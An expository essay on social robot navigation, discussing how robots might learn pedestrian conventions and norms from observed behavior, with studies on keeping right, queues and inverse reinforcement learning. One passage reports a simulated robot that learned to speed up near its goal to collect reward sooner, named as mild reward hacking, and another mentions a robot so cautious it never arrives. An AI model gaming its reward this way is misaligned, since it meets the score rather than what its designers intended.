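# Social Navigation as a Small-Scale Test of Learning Unwritten Norms from Behavior

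## Robots among pedestrians and the idea of a small-scale test

Social navigation is the part of robotics that deals with moving a robot to its goal among people without making things worse for them. It covers delivery robots on pavements, cleaning machines in airports, robotic wheelchairs and museum guides, and researchers have worked on it for about three decades. Much of the difficulty comes from rules that pedestrians follow but can seldom state, so some researchers also treat the field as a small test of the larger question of whether a machine can learn people's unwritten rules by watching what they do.

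Two people who meet head-on in a corridor have a few seconds to settle which side each will take, how fast to walk, how much room to leave, and who gives way if there is no room for both. They usually do this without speaking, so each has little to go on except the other's movements. A walker can respond by changing direction, speed or both, and Huber, Su and colleagues (2014), in *Adjustments of Speed and Path when Avoiding Collisions with Another Pedestrian*, noted that earlier studies had not established how people combine the two. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) describes laboratory members who played clerk and customer in a mock shop and squeezed past each other in its narrow corridors. They normally stepped to opposite sides, but on rare occasions both ended up on the same side, and then one of them, always a customer, stopped to let the other through.

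Sometimes the negotiation fails, and both people step the same way, then both step back. Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, simulated this "salsa" with two walkers who each planned their own path and guessed the other's from position and heading. Out of 100 meetings per setting, 6 turned into salsas when neither walker expected the other to favor a side, 3 when both expected to pass on the right, and 26 when their expectations clashed. In the last setting, 25 runs ended in a collision. The drop from 6 to 3 is too small to rely on, but the jump to 26 suggests that people avoid a good deal of bumping because they already share an expectation before they meet. However, Siebinga found no recorded salsas to check the model against, and the simulated walkers could not wave or say "after you".

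### What a robot has to get right

Robots now have to take part in these negotiations. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) reports that delivery robots carry takeaway orders through American cities of all sizes, and that people have been kicking and toppling them all year. Three men in Sacramento captioned their video of one attack "Protecting the world from AI", so the anger may have little to do with how the machines steer. The business is still growing. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the operator Serve Robotics moved into Chicago neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

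These machines can mostly avoid hitting people, but people want more from them than that. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of two cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. Everyone stops. Nobody can tell whether the robot is giving way or stuck, so after a few seconds the people walk around it. The robot then sets off again toward the mother and child, who have to hurry to get clear. Brown and colleagues chose their clips as illustrations, so the footage doesn't show how often this happens. But *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes similar encounters on city pavements, where hurried pedestrians looking down at their phones kept meeting knee-high delivery robots, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions.

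Good behavior therefore has to mean more than avoiding collisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of discussions at a 2022 symposium, defines a socially navigating robot as one that interacts with humans or other robots and reaches its goals while adjusting its behavior so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. The paper lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell where the robot is going), politeness, social competency (following local norms, the patterns people expect of one another and hold one another to), understanding other agents, proactivity (taking the initiative to prevent or break a deadlock) and responding appropriately to context. Context determines how much each of the other seven counts. A hospital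 robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite, and a robot in a narrow corridor has to come closer to people than it should in a wide hall.

*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes rules rather than experience, defining the task as reaching a goal efficiently while abiding by social rules. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) is closer to Francis and colleagues. It says the robot should cause people as little disturbance and discomfort as possible and look for a socially acceptable way to resolve conflicts, even if its own task suffers somewhat. For example, a robot that kept strictly to the right while a planeload of passengers poured out of a gate would be following a rule but making the walk unpleasant for everyone. That is a failure by the standards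 of Francis and colleagues and of Singamaneni and colleagues, but a definition that required only rule-following might allow it. Laser scanners can't measure people's experience, so judging a robot by it requires asking people or finding a measurable proxy.

### Three ways to teach it

Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe each walker, human or robot, as trading a private cost, such as time to the goal, against a social cost. They leave open what the social cost contains, saying that researchers are still working it out. Early robots such as RHINO and MINERVA, which guided museum visitors in Bonn and Washington in the late 1990s, had no social cost and treated people as moving obstacles that would not respond to them. Later engineers defined social costs by hand, for instance with a zone of personal space around each pedestrian. People can inspect these rules, but *HumAIN* (2026) notes that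 the rules often need a lot of tuning before they work in complicated scenes. Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, argue that norms are so loosely specified, and vary so much between cultures, that the most successful approach is to learn them from watching people.

A policy is the rule by which a machine chooses its next action in each situation, such as how much to steer and how fast to drive given the positions of nearby people. A reward function assigns a numerical score to situations and actions, which the learner tries to maximize. Many papers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A demonstration is a recorded example of behavior from which a machine learns, and the demonstrator is the person who produced it, either by walking or by steering the robot.

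Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations directly, so nobody has to write down a goal. Behavior cloning, its simplest form, pairs the sensor readings at each moment of a recording with what the demonstrator did next, and trains the policy to produce a similar action from those readings. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected over 11 hours of data on a crowded university campus and found that plain behavior cloning was not good enough. Better design and training on the same data cut collisions per meter sixfold and tripled the success rate. This is encouraging for robotics, but it somewhat complicates using robots as a test, because a robot's bad manners may only mean that its builders chose a poor network.

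Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function under which the recorded behavior would be a good choice, and a planner then maximizes that reward in new situations. If people in the recordings repeatedly walk around pairs in conversation, although the straight line between them is shorter, the inferred reward will be lower for paths that pass through a conversation. The hope is that this penalty still applies in a hall of a different shape, where a copied path would be useless.

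Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations when an engineer writes the reward function, because the policy improves by trial and error. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (Siebinga and Abbink, 2025) gives a clear example. Its simulated robot received small rewards for progress along a pavement and a large one for reaching the far end. It received small penalties for straying from the desired speed and heading and for large or jerky control inputs, and heavy penalties for colliding or leaving the pavement. It practiced 12,000 times, first on an empty pavement, then with a pedestrian standing still, then with the simulated walker from the salsa model. In 200 test encounters it never collided.

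It had also learned to pick a side early, which made its path easy for the simulated walker to predict, and to speed up near the end of the pavement to collect the large reward sooner. Nobody had written either habit into the reward. Speeding up is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while missing what its author meant it to capture.

Like most people who use this method, Siebinga and Abbink trained in simulation, and they warn that nobody has yet validated their simulated walker against real pedestrians. Training among real people is worse because, as Han and colleagues point out, a robot learning by trial and error will inevitably collide with some of them.

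### Why treat walking as a test

Johnson and Kuipers cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the concern that robots without social norms could cause harm even while pursuing goals that humans gave them. They therefore wanted to study how a machine can learn norms from experience, and walking in corridors met their two requirements. The norms had to govern behavior that is meaningful in the physical world, which ruled out artificial games, and the interactions had to last seconds to minutes so that experimenters would not wait weeks for each result. Their robotic wheelchair, which learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, passed 61 oncoming people in about an hour and a half of driving.

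Johnson and Kuipers's argument also depends on the small case resembling the large one. They put all norms on a single spectrum, with moral principles about lying and stealing toward one end and conventions such as the side of the road toward the other, and they hold that norms all along it steer individuals away from selfishness and toward the good of society. This is the part of their argument most open to doubt. Francis and colleagues observe that without a norm there is no reason to prefer the left or the right; people only have to agree. They keep to one side because others do, and the other side would have served as well. Nobody thinks the rule against theft is arbitrary in that way. But some norms of walking are more than conventions. Leaving extra room for someone on crutches makes sense whichever side people keep to, and a robot that learned only the local side would not have learned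 to do it.

Karnan's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, draws the connection to AI safety more directly and calls robot navigation a value alignment problem. Value alignment here means that a machine's objectives lead to behavior that fits what people intend and prefer. In Karnan's examples, a robot sent to a spot outdoors by a collision-free route may trample a flower bed on the way, another cuts through a group of people, and a third is so cautious that it stops and never reaches its destination. All three robots are working and do what their objectives reward, but those objectives leave out part of what people want.

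Karnan's remedy is to learn from demonstrations, which the dissertation explicitly assumes already contain aligned behavior. This assumption has some merit for walking. People pass one another without trouble many times a day, so ordinary walking is probably better evidence of what people accept than most recorded conduct. But a demonstrator can be running late or clumsy with a joystick, and the recording includes the effects of that too. Karnan also writes mostly about the intentions of the robot's operator or owner, which is reasonable when the choice is between grass and gravel. On a crowded pavement, however, the people who have to put up with the robot are mostly strangers to its owner, and the method serves them only as far as the demonstrator was considerate.

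Pavements suit this kind of test better than roads do. Roads have a written code, signs and painted lanes, so an engineer can program a car to drive on the right without ever watching a driver, and can check a learned policy against the written rules. Those rules don't settle every situation, however. Francis and colleagues describe several cars at a four-way stop, where overly cautious drivers all wait until one goes first or waves the others through. Pavements and corridors mostly have no written rules. Pedestrians in Japan tend to avoid each other on the left and those in continental Europe on the right, according to *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, and few of them ever read a rule about it.

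Queues are harder for a robot to handle than the choice of which side to pass on. One of the airport robots that Brown and colleagues filmed headed for the gap between the first and second customers waiting at a café, who moved apart for it. The robot stopped, wiggled, stayed where it was for a while, and finally went around the end of the line, where a third customer had to get out of its way. For collision avoidance, the customers were just obstacles with a space between them, but any traveler could see that they were a queue and that people don't walk through it. To behave properly there, a robot has to get the rule from somewhere, and the obvious source is what people do.

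Researchers who have tried to teach robots this way have run into four problems. Several reward functions fit the same recorded walk equally well, but they can lead to different behavior in places without recordings. Demonstrators differ, so a policy that averages over them may behave like none of them. Simulated pedestrians do not behave quite like real ones, and a policy can come to depend on the difference. Conventions change with the place, the situation and the kind of robot, so what a robot learned correctly in one setting can be wrong in another.

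## When a habit of walking counts as a norm

Recordings of people walking show a robot what people do, but good manners depend on what people expect of one another, which the robot has to infer. In an office corridor, most people may keep right, cut the corner on the way to the stairs and look at their phones. A newcomer who did none of these things would bother other people only by walking on the left.

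### Four things that look alike on a recording

A regularity is any pattern in what people do, whatever its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists eating, sleeping and breathing as examples of regularities that nobody would call conventions.

Many regularities come from personal preferences that happen to agree. A personal preference here is a choice that someone would make whatever other people did. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses umbrellas as an example. Almost everybody carries one on a rainy day, and everybody knows this, but each person would carry one anyway to stay dry. Bicchieri calls such a shared habit a custom. People can prefer something without liking it more. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it will prefer vanilla, and a walker with a bad knee may prefer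 to stay within reach of the wall.

A convention is a regularity that people keep to because others do, where another pattern would have served as well. This is roughly the account that the philosopher David Lewis gave in his 1969 book *Convention*, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do it. Two people walking toward each other have such a problem. If a smooth pass is worth 1 to each of them and a blocked one is worth 0, the possibilities look like this:

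| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will keep right with probability *q*. Keeping right then works with probability *q* and keeping left with probability 1 − *q*, so right is the better choice whenever *q* is above one half. The choice depends only on what A expects B to do, not on anything about the right side itself. If everyone expects others to keep right, everyone does best by keeping right, and the expectation comes true, as it would for left.

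Lewis calls a regularity a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to, and people have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also want everyone to conform so long as at least all but one do, and would want the same for some rival regularity if people followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", a change the definition certainly needs in order to cover pedestrians.

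The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, and imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Someone who has never left a town where people keep right may also know of no alternative, yet still seems to be following a convention. A robot trained only in that town would know no more about keeping left than the residents do.

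*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), sets out precise conditions for a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think these members ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). For some people the normative expectation is sufficient, while others conform only if they might otherwise be punished.

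Without the normative expectation, a norm is only descriptive, like a fashion. Bicchieri credits the term "descriptive norm" to the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for what people commonly do. Psychologists contrast it with injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri finds the usual sense of "descriptive norm" too vague because it covers carrying umbrellas as well as following fashions, and reserves the term for behavior that people would drop if they thought others had dropped it. A robot that tallies how people walk has found a descriptive norm in the loose sense, but whether it has found anything more depends on why people walk that way, which the tally doesn't record.

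### Keeping right, cutting corners, phones and queues

Keeping right is a convention, and conventions change when expectations change. On September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. As Bicchieri recounts, the switch went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to keep driving on the left once everyone expected others to drive on the right.

It is less clear whether keeping right is also a norm. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. Each person knows that others expect and want them to conform, and that conforming is in their own interest, so people who see a lapse tend to reproach or distrust the offender. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational people could keep to a convention without ever treating it as a norm. Bicchieri suggests that the tendency is strong when breaking the convention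 hurts other people. A trader on the stock exchange floor who uses the wrong hand signals only loses a deal, but a driver on the wrong side of the road endangers others and gets blamed for it. A pedestrian on the wrong side only makes someone sidestep, which is closer to the trader's case, so any norm here is probably weak.

Johnson and Kuipers cite experimental evidence that many people also keep to their side when nobody is coming. A lone walker has no one to coordinate with, so the convention has become an automatic habit. Bicchieri stresses that people follow even important norms without thinking about them, and become aware of the underlying beliefs only when something disturbs those beliefs.

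Cutting a corner saves a few steps whatever anyone else does, so when many people do it, the pattern mostly reflects personal preferences. Johnson and Kuipers want a robot not to do it because it increases the chance of a collision. This is what Bicchieri calls a prudential "ought". It is wise advice for anyone who doesn't want to bump into people, but it doesn't imply that they owe it to anybody. Where people keep right, though, the inside of a left turn lies on the oncoming side, so someone who cuts that corner also breaks the convention and may surprise whoever is coming around it. Cutting a right-hand corner does not cross the oncoming side. A robot that recorded many people cutting left-hand corners in a nearly empty building could easily learn that this is how to turn left.

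Walking while looking at a phone is common, but no norm supports it. People read their messages because they want to, and would do so even if everyone else stopped. The people who have to step around them may well disapprove. Bicchieri makes a similar point about bribery, which can be widespread in a society where many people condemn it. If a robot treated common behavior as good manners, it would learn from a pavement full of phone users to drift and react late.

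Joining the end of a queue is a norm in the full sense. Everyone in line would like to be served sooner, so they are tempted to walk to the front, whereas two people choosing which side to pass on face no such temptation. People stay in line partly because they believe that others wait their turn and think everyone should. Bicchieri cites an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram had students push into ticket queues. More often than not, the people waiting objected, with anything from dirty looks to shoves.

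Bicchieri adds two cases that would be hard to tell apart using position data from a ceiling camera, because in both a person walks to the front of a line and stays there. In the first, a newcomer pays the first person in line to be let in ahead. Bicchieri's students are outraged by this, because everyone behind has to wait longer. In the second, someone at the back pays to trade places with the person at the front, so nobody else waits longer. Many people still dislike the deal, but they usually don't feel entitled to complain.

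Rules against doing something are especially hard to learn by watching, because the forbidden act seldom occurs. One of Bicchieri's examples is the rule against staring at people one passes, which foreigners have to learn by trial and error. If nobody walks through the middle of a queue in a week of footage, there may be a norm against it, or nobody may have needed to go that way.

### How Vulcan turned counts into a rule

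Johnson and Kuipers's robotic wheelchair, Vulcan, learned only from frequency, so it is a good case for seeing how much a robot can learn by counting. Its map divided a building into corridors and places, joined by gateways such as the openings where corridors meet. On this map the robot could only travel along a corridor or cross a gateway, and it learned a separate preference for each.

To learn which part of a corridor people prefer, Vulcan used laser scanners to measure each passing pedestrian's position between the walls. The software rescaled this position to a number between 0 (the wall on the walker's left) and 1 (the wall on the walker's right), so that people walking in opposite directions were counted the same way. It then divided the range into equal bins and calculated the fraction of readings in each. If 100 readings fell into four bins as 10, 20, 40 and 30, the learned probabilities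 would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

People also respond to whoever else is in the corridor, which makes plain counting difficult. With *N* bins, two directions of travel and *K* other people, there are (2*N*)^*K* possible arrangements, or 8,000 for ten bins and three people. Johnson and Kuipers therefore divided the corridor into a few lengthwise strips and recorded only whether the nearest person in each was coming, going or absent. Two strips give nine possible situations, few enough to collect data on each. For gateways, the software sorted the counts by how many people were coming through the other way.

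A planner needs costs rather than probabilities. Johnson and Kuipers write that the cost of a position is proportional to the learned probability of *not* being there, so places where people often walk have low costs and places they avoid have high ones. In the four-bin example, the third bin would have the lowest cost and the first the highest. The formula printed beside this explanation appears to contradict it, because it divides by the probability of not being there, which would give the most popular part of the corridor the highest cost. Since the robot did move toward the side that people use, the software almost certainly followed the verbal rule.

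The planner added this social cost to an existing cost for being close to walls and other obstacles, and used the sum to find the best route to the goal from every point on the map. Moving to the lower-cost side of the corridor therefore counted as progress. Several times a second, the planner chose a path for the next few seconds by weighing progress against the probability of hitting something. Because the counts described travel along corridors in general, the robot could use them in buildings it had never visited.

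No step in this procedure tests whether people expect one another to keep right. Johnson and Kuipers write that Vulcan observes a bias in people's positions and "interprets this bias as a social norm that it should follow", but that interpretation is the builders' assumption.

They tested the result by driving a figure-of-eight loop through university corridors for about 90 minutes with the new planner and about 90 minutes with the old one, at varying times of day. The passers-by did not know about the experiment, and one of the authors was in charge of the chair in case of danger. These are the average results, with positions measured from each walker's own left:

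| | Old planner | Planner with learned norm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Robot's position at gateways | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrians' position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrians' position at gateways | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Oncoming people passed on the robot's left | 59.5% of 42 | 88.5% of 61 |
| Distance when passing | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

The robot clearly learned to keep right. Passing distance hardly changed, as expected, because the same part of the planner kept the robot away from people in both conditions. The comparison of passing sides is the strongest evidence because it counts separate encounters. The comparison of positions is weaker evidence than its tiny p-values suggest. The test statistic for the robot's corridor position is 349, which is possible only if the calculation treated thousands of successive laser readings as independent observations.

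### Did the robot strengthen the norm or just take up room?

The pedestrians' shift from 0.55 to 0.62, about 15 to 20 centimeters, is the most interesting result. Johnson and Kuipers read it as a sign that norms reinforce themselves. They conjecture that a robot on the expected side is easier to predict, which makes people nearby more likely to keep to their own side.

A simpler explanation is that people moved right because the robot was in the way. A wheelchair that keeps right leaves more room on its left, which is the right-hand side of anyone walking toward it. Someone who had never heard of keeping right would move the same way to get around a cart in the same place.

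The gateway results slightly favor this simpler reading. The robot moved well to the right there too, but pedestrians walked where they had before. If its example had made people more observant of the norm in general, they would probably have moved at least somewhat to the right at gateways as well. The evidence is weak, though, because a gateway may leave people less room to shift.

Other observations could distinguish the two explanations more clearly. People walking in the same direction as the robot would move right if it were strengthening the norm, but left if they were only making room for it to overtake. Johnson and Kuipers report only a single average for all pedestrians, so their results don't show which happened. If the robot drove on the left and people moved to their own left just as readily, they would be yielding space rather than following a norm. Wall cameras could also show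 whether people still kept further right after the robot had gone.

Making room is also part of how a convention works. In the table of payoffs above, a walker who sees the other person heading right does best by going right too, and needs no further motive. Johnson and Kuipers could therefore be correct that Vulcan strengthened the pattern, even if every pedestrian was only avoiding a wheelchair. The shift does not show that people came to think anyone *ought* to keep right. Robots that practice only with copies of themselves in simulation can also settle on a common side, with no human expectations involved.

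The robot's influence on people also makes it harder to learn from them. Vulcan gathered its training data while the old planner kept it near the middle of the corridor, so some of the people it recorded were getting around the wheelchair. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that a robot that stays in one building could keep refining what it has learned there. It would then be learning from people who were reacting to behavior it had learned earlier.

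When the robot moved right by 0.18, pedestrians moved by 0.07, or about 0.39 times as far. For a rough estimate, suppose this ratio always holds, pedestrians in the test with the old planner stand in for the training data, and the robot adopts the average position of the people it last recorded. It would start at 0.48, move to 0.55, then to 0.58, and settle at about 0.59. That would do no harm, although the robot would have recorded a stronger norm than the one it started with. But Vulcan didn't copy the average. It went 0.16 to the right of center when people were 0.05 to the right, roughly three times as far. If it exaggerated by the same factor in the next round, it would aim for about 0.88, nearly against the wall, and only its penalty for being close to obstacles would stop it.

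The pattern could also start by accident. In a building where people had no habit either way, a badly calibrated robotic wheelchair that pulled to the left would push people to their own left, record them there, and infer that the local custom was to keep left. Its builders could guard against this by recording people while no robot is around, or by picking the robot's side at random to separate people's responses to it from what they would have done anyway.

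### Keeping to the usual side and doing well

One hallway experiment did include a random choice of side. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared ways of making a robot legible. In the experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a laboratory hallway two meters wide, putting stickers on boards at each end, while a robot drove the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot.

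The robot's software modeled what a pedestrian would guess from its movements. For each intention *g* that the robot might have, it computed how badly the path so far fitted that intention, *C*(path, *g*), and set the probability that the pedestrian would guess *g* as

P(*g* | path) = exp(−*C*(path, *g*)/λ) / Σ exp(−*C*(path, *g*′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the possible intentions *g*′. The number λ stands for inattention. When it is very large, every intention looks equally likely to the pedestrian, and when it is close to zero, the pedestrian is sure of the best-fitting one. A legible robot earns reward for paths that make its true intention probable, especially early on. The formula has no term for what people expect before the robot moves, so a pedestrian's prior belief that others keep right plays no part in it.

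One version of the robot signaled no intention and only avoided collisions. Another signaled its destination, which is obvious in a hallway anyway. A third signaled the side on which it would pass, which the experimenters had assigned at random. The remaining two also signaled a side but adapted it to the person's movements. To compare the versions, Goyal and colleagues calculated how long before the closest approach it was clear that the robot and the person would pass at a comfortable distance, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

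Over all encounters, 69% settled on the same side, far more than chance would produce, so a convention was evidently at work. But keeping to it did not go together with doing well:

| Robot's signal | Passed on the usual side | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 81% | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
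| Random side | 51% | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |

The robot that signaled its destination kept to the usual side most often but did worst on the other measures. Goyal and colleagues explain that a robot which signals no side leaves the choice to the person, who usually picks the customary one. The high rate of conformity therefore came almost entirely from people adjusting to the robot. People who met it complained that it ignored where they were, and their walking was the least smooth. The random-side robot passed on the unusual side about half the time, yet people settled the encounter about a second earlier and walked more smoothly. The two adaptive robots received higher competence ratings, 5.66 and 5.75.

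A count of passes on the customary side is therefore a poor measure of a robot's manners on its own, because the result would be the same if the pedestrians had done all the adjusting. Vulcan's 88.5% is probably better evidence, because the robot itself had moved over.

The comments on the random-side robot also suggest how people felt about the convention. One person remarked that it "didn't adapt to my walking style" and another found it aimless. None of the complaints that Goyal and colleagues quote is about the robot being on the wrong side. People seem to have thought that the robot should respond to them and stay out of their way, and that they could give up their usual side if the other party made its choice clear. This is only suggestive, since nobody asked them about sides. The participants were also mostly young people from one university, who met the robot one at a time while it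 moved at a slow 0.33 meters per second.

A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked at 0.96 meters per second, slower than the undistracted group's 1.11. Passes still settled up to a second and a half earlier with the adaptive robots than with the one that gave no signal, but the distracted walkers rated all the robots about the same. A researcher who relied on questionnaires alone would have missed the difference.

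### From "people do this" to "people expect this"

For a convention, a robot can mostly do without this step, because the calculation with *q* needs only a belief about what the other person will do. The robot can sensibly keep right because most people do, whether or not anyone would reproach it for keeping left. Johnson and Kuipers's shortcut works for the behavior they chose, and if they are wrong about the "ought", little harm is done. But the same counting procedure would run the same way on queues, corners and phones, and nothing in its output would show that these cases are different.

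When a pattern of walking might be a norm, the robot's builders need evidence about people's expectations. Bicchieri recommends asking people what they would do if most others behaved differently. It is even better to run an experiment that tells one group how others have behaved, tells a second group nothing, and compares what the two groups then do. A delivery robot can't interview pedestrians, but it could record how they react when somebody breaks a pattern. The dirty looks that queue-jumpers got in Milgram's study are better evidence of a norm than any number of orderly queues, and a robot that logs only positions would miss them.

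Reactions can also mislead. Bicchieri describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a rule they privately dislike because each assumes the others support it. A UNICEF study found that, in the median country, half of the caregivers who disapproved of physically punishing children did it anyway. Bicchieri thinks some may do so because they fear others would see them as weak or uncaring parents. A machine that correctly learned such an expectation and acted on it would help preserve a rule that hardly anyone wants. Which side of a corridor people use has less serious consequences, which is one reason walking is an easy place to start.

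Even with better evidence about expectations, a recorded walk remains ambiguous. Someone walking close to the right-hand wall may be following a convention or about to turn right, and the recorded positions can be identical until the turn. More footage would help distinguish these two cases, but researchers have proved that behavior alone does not determine the reward behind it.

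## Why the same walk fits many rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), many reward functions usually fit the same recorded behavior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a widely used form of IRL, built to predict taxi drivers' routes. Roboticists have since applied it to pedestrians.

### From recorded paths to a reward

The method starts by describing every path with a few numbers, called features. For a walk, these might be its length, the share spent on the right-hand side, and the number of times the walker came within arm's length of somebody. Ziebart and colleagues described each taxi route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

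The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features:

reward(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

The features come from the recording, and the machine has to find the weights θ. A large negative weight on closeness, for instance, would mean people go well out of their way to avoid it.

People usually take paths with a high reward, but not always. The method therefore gives each path the probability

P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z,

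where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name of the method comes from the reason for this formula. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features of the recorded paths. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it favors no path more than those averages require, and it has this exponential form.

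Finally, the computer adjusts the weights until the model's predicted average features match the recorded ones. The weight on keeping right goes up if people kept right more often than the model predicts, and down if they did so less often.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that 88 of 100 people walking down a corridor keep right. Let the only feature be 1 for keeping right and 0 for keeping left. Then

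P(right) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1).

At θ = 0 the model predicts that half of the walkers keep right, which is too few, so the weight rises until the prediction is 88%. At that point θ is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their weights to satellite-positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles. On trips held out of training, the model's top-ranked route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. But they call recovering the exact weights "an ill-posed problem", because many sets of weights, even all zeros, make the recorded routes optimal. They did not claim to have found out what the drivers wanted. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper proposed IRL algorithms, had met the same problem. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice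 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they dealt with it by requiring the demonstrator's behavior to beat every alternative by a margin.

If a driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the features being matched, a learner whose routes have the same average features as the driver's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Matching features is therefore enough for driving like a Pittsburgh taxi driver in Pittsburgh, but it doesn't determine which weights to use in a place where the features combine differently.

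### Robots that learned from walkers

*Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (Henry, Vollmer and colleagues, 2010) was among the first papers to use the method for crowds. It lists several things a walker might consider, including moving with the flow, avoiding dense areas, walking on a preferred side and reaching the goal quickly. Its features cover crowd density, the speed and direction of nearby people, and distance, but not which side people walk on. Where people keep right, those going the same way as the robot are mostly on the right, so a weight on moving with the flow would also capture any preference for a side. The trained weights penalized moving with the flow only slightly and other directions much more, which Henry and colleagues found intuitively appealing. A crowd of strict right-walkers who cared nothing about the flow could have produced similar weights. The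 demonstrations also came from a crowd simulator, so the planner learned the habits of simulated people.

Kim and Pineau applied the approach to a real robotic wheelchair with a depth camera and compared its paths with those of people. Baghi and Dudek (2021) explain in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this project used a Bayesian variant, which produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single set of weights. The distribution represents the ambiguity about the reward, although the wheelchair still has to choose one path.

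In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues assigned a joint probability to the paths of everyone in an encounter, because each person's path depends on the others'. Their model first gives the probability of each combination of passing sides, then of the smooth paths within it. They trained it on an hour of four people walking between numbered spots in a room, reading and memorizing newspaper articles so that they would not think about their walking. Ten judges then watched animations and guessed whether each showed people or a program. They judged 79% of the real scenes to be human, 68% of the model's, and 35% of those from a hand-designed model in which walkers attract and repel each other like particles. This is good evidence that the model produces humanlike paths in that setting. But other rewards that fit the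 same walks equally well would pass this test equally well, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

Later work, including Baghi and Dudek's, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. A network can represent preferences that no weighted sum of simple features can, but it also allows many more rewards that fit the same walk.

### One doorway, fifteen demonstrations

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the neural version to a simulated narrow doorway, where a robot has to get through while a person comes the other way. Human experts provided 15 demonstrations from seven combinations of starting points and goals.

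The S-MEDIRL program divides the six-by-six-meter area around the door into 3,600 squares, and a neural network assigns a reward to each. The inputs are a picture of the scene from above, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. Because the person moves, the network produces a new reward map as the scene changes. Training compares where the expert went over the next ten grid steps with where the current map would send the robot, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

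Fifteen demonstrations leave most squares unvisited and hardly constrain the reward there. To fill this gap, Kathuria and colleagues added copies of each demonstration that began at six random points near the robot's real starting point, and they penalized the network for giving neighboring squares very different rewards. Both methods rely on assumptions about what the expert would have done or liked, which seem reasonable for a floor. Without the smoothing penalty, the robot sometimes got stuck on spurious local peaks in the reward map.

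They tested the robot on 13 new layouts of the same doorway, five times each. A standard collision-avoidance program reached the goal only in the three layouts where nobody had to give way, and ended in deadlock in the other ten. Adding a rule that sent the robot back to its starting point after ten seconds of deadlock raised the success rate to about 82% of runs. The learned reward without smoothing did equally well, and S-MEDIRL reached 92%. With 65 runs per program, that is roughly 60 successes against 53, so the advantage of smoothing may partly be luck. The learned robots were clearly faster than the rule-based one. In one layout S-MEDIRL finished in 44 seconds and the rule-based robot in 89, because the learned robot waited to one side from the start, while the rule-based one first blocked the doorway and then backed out.

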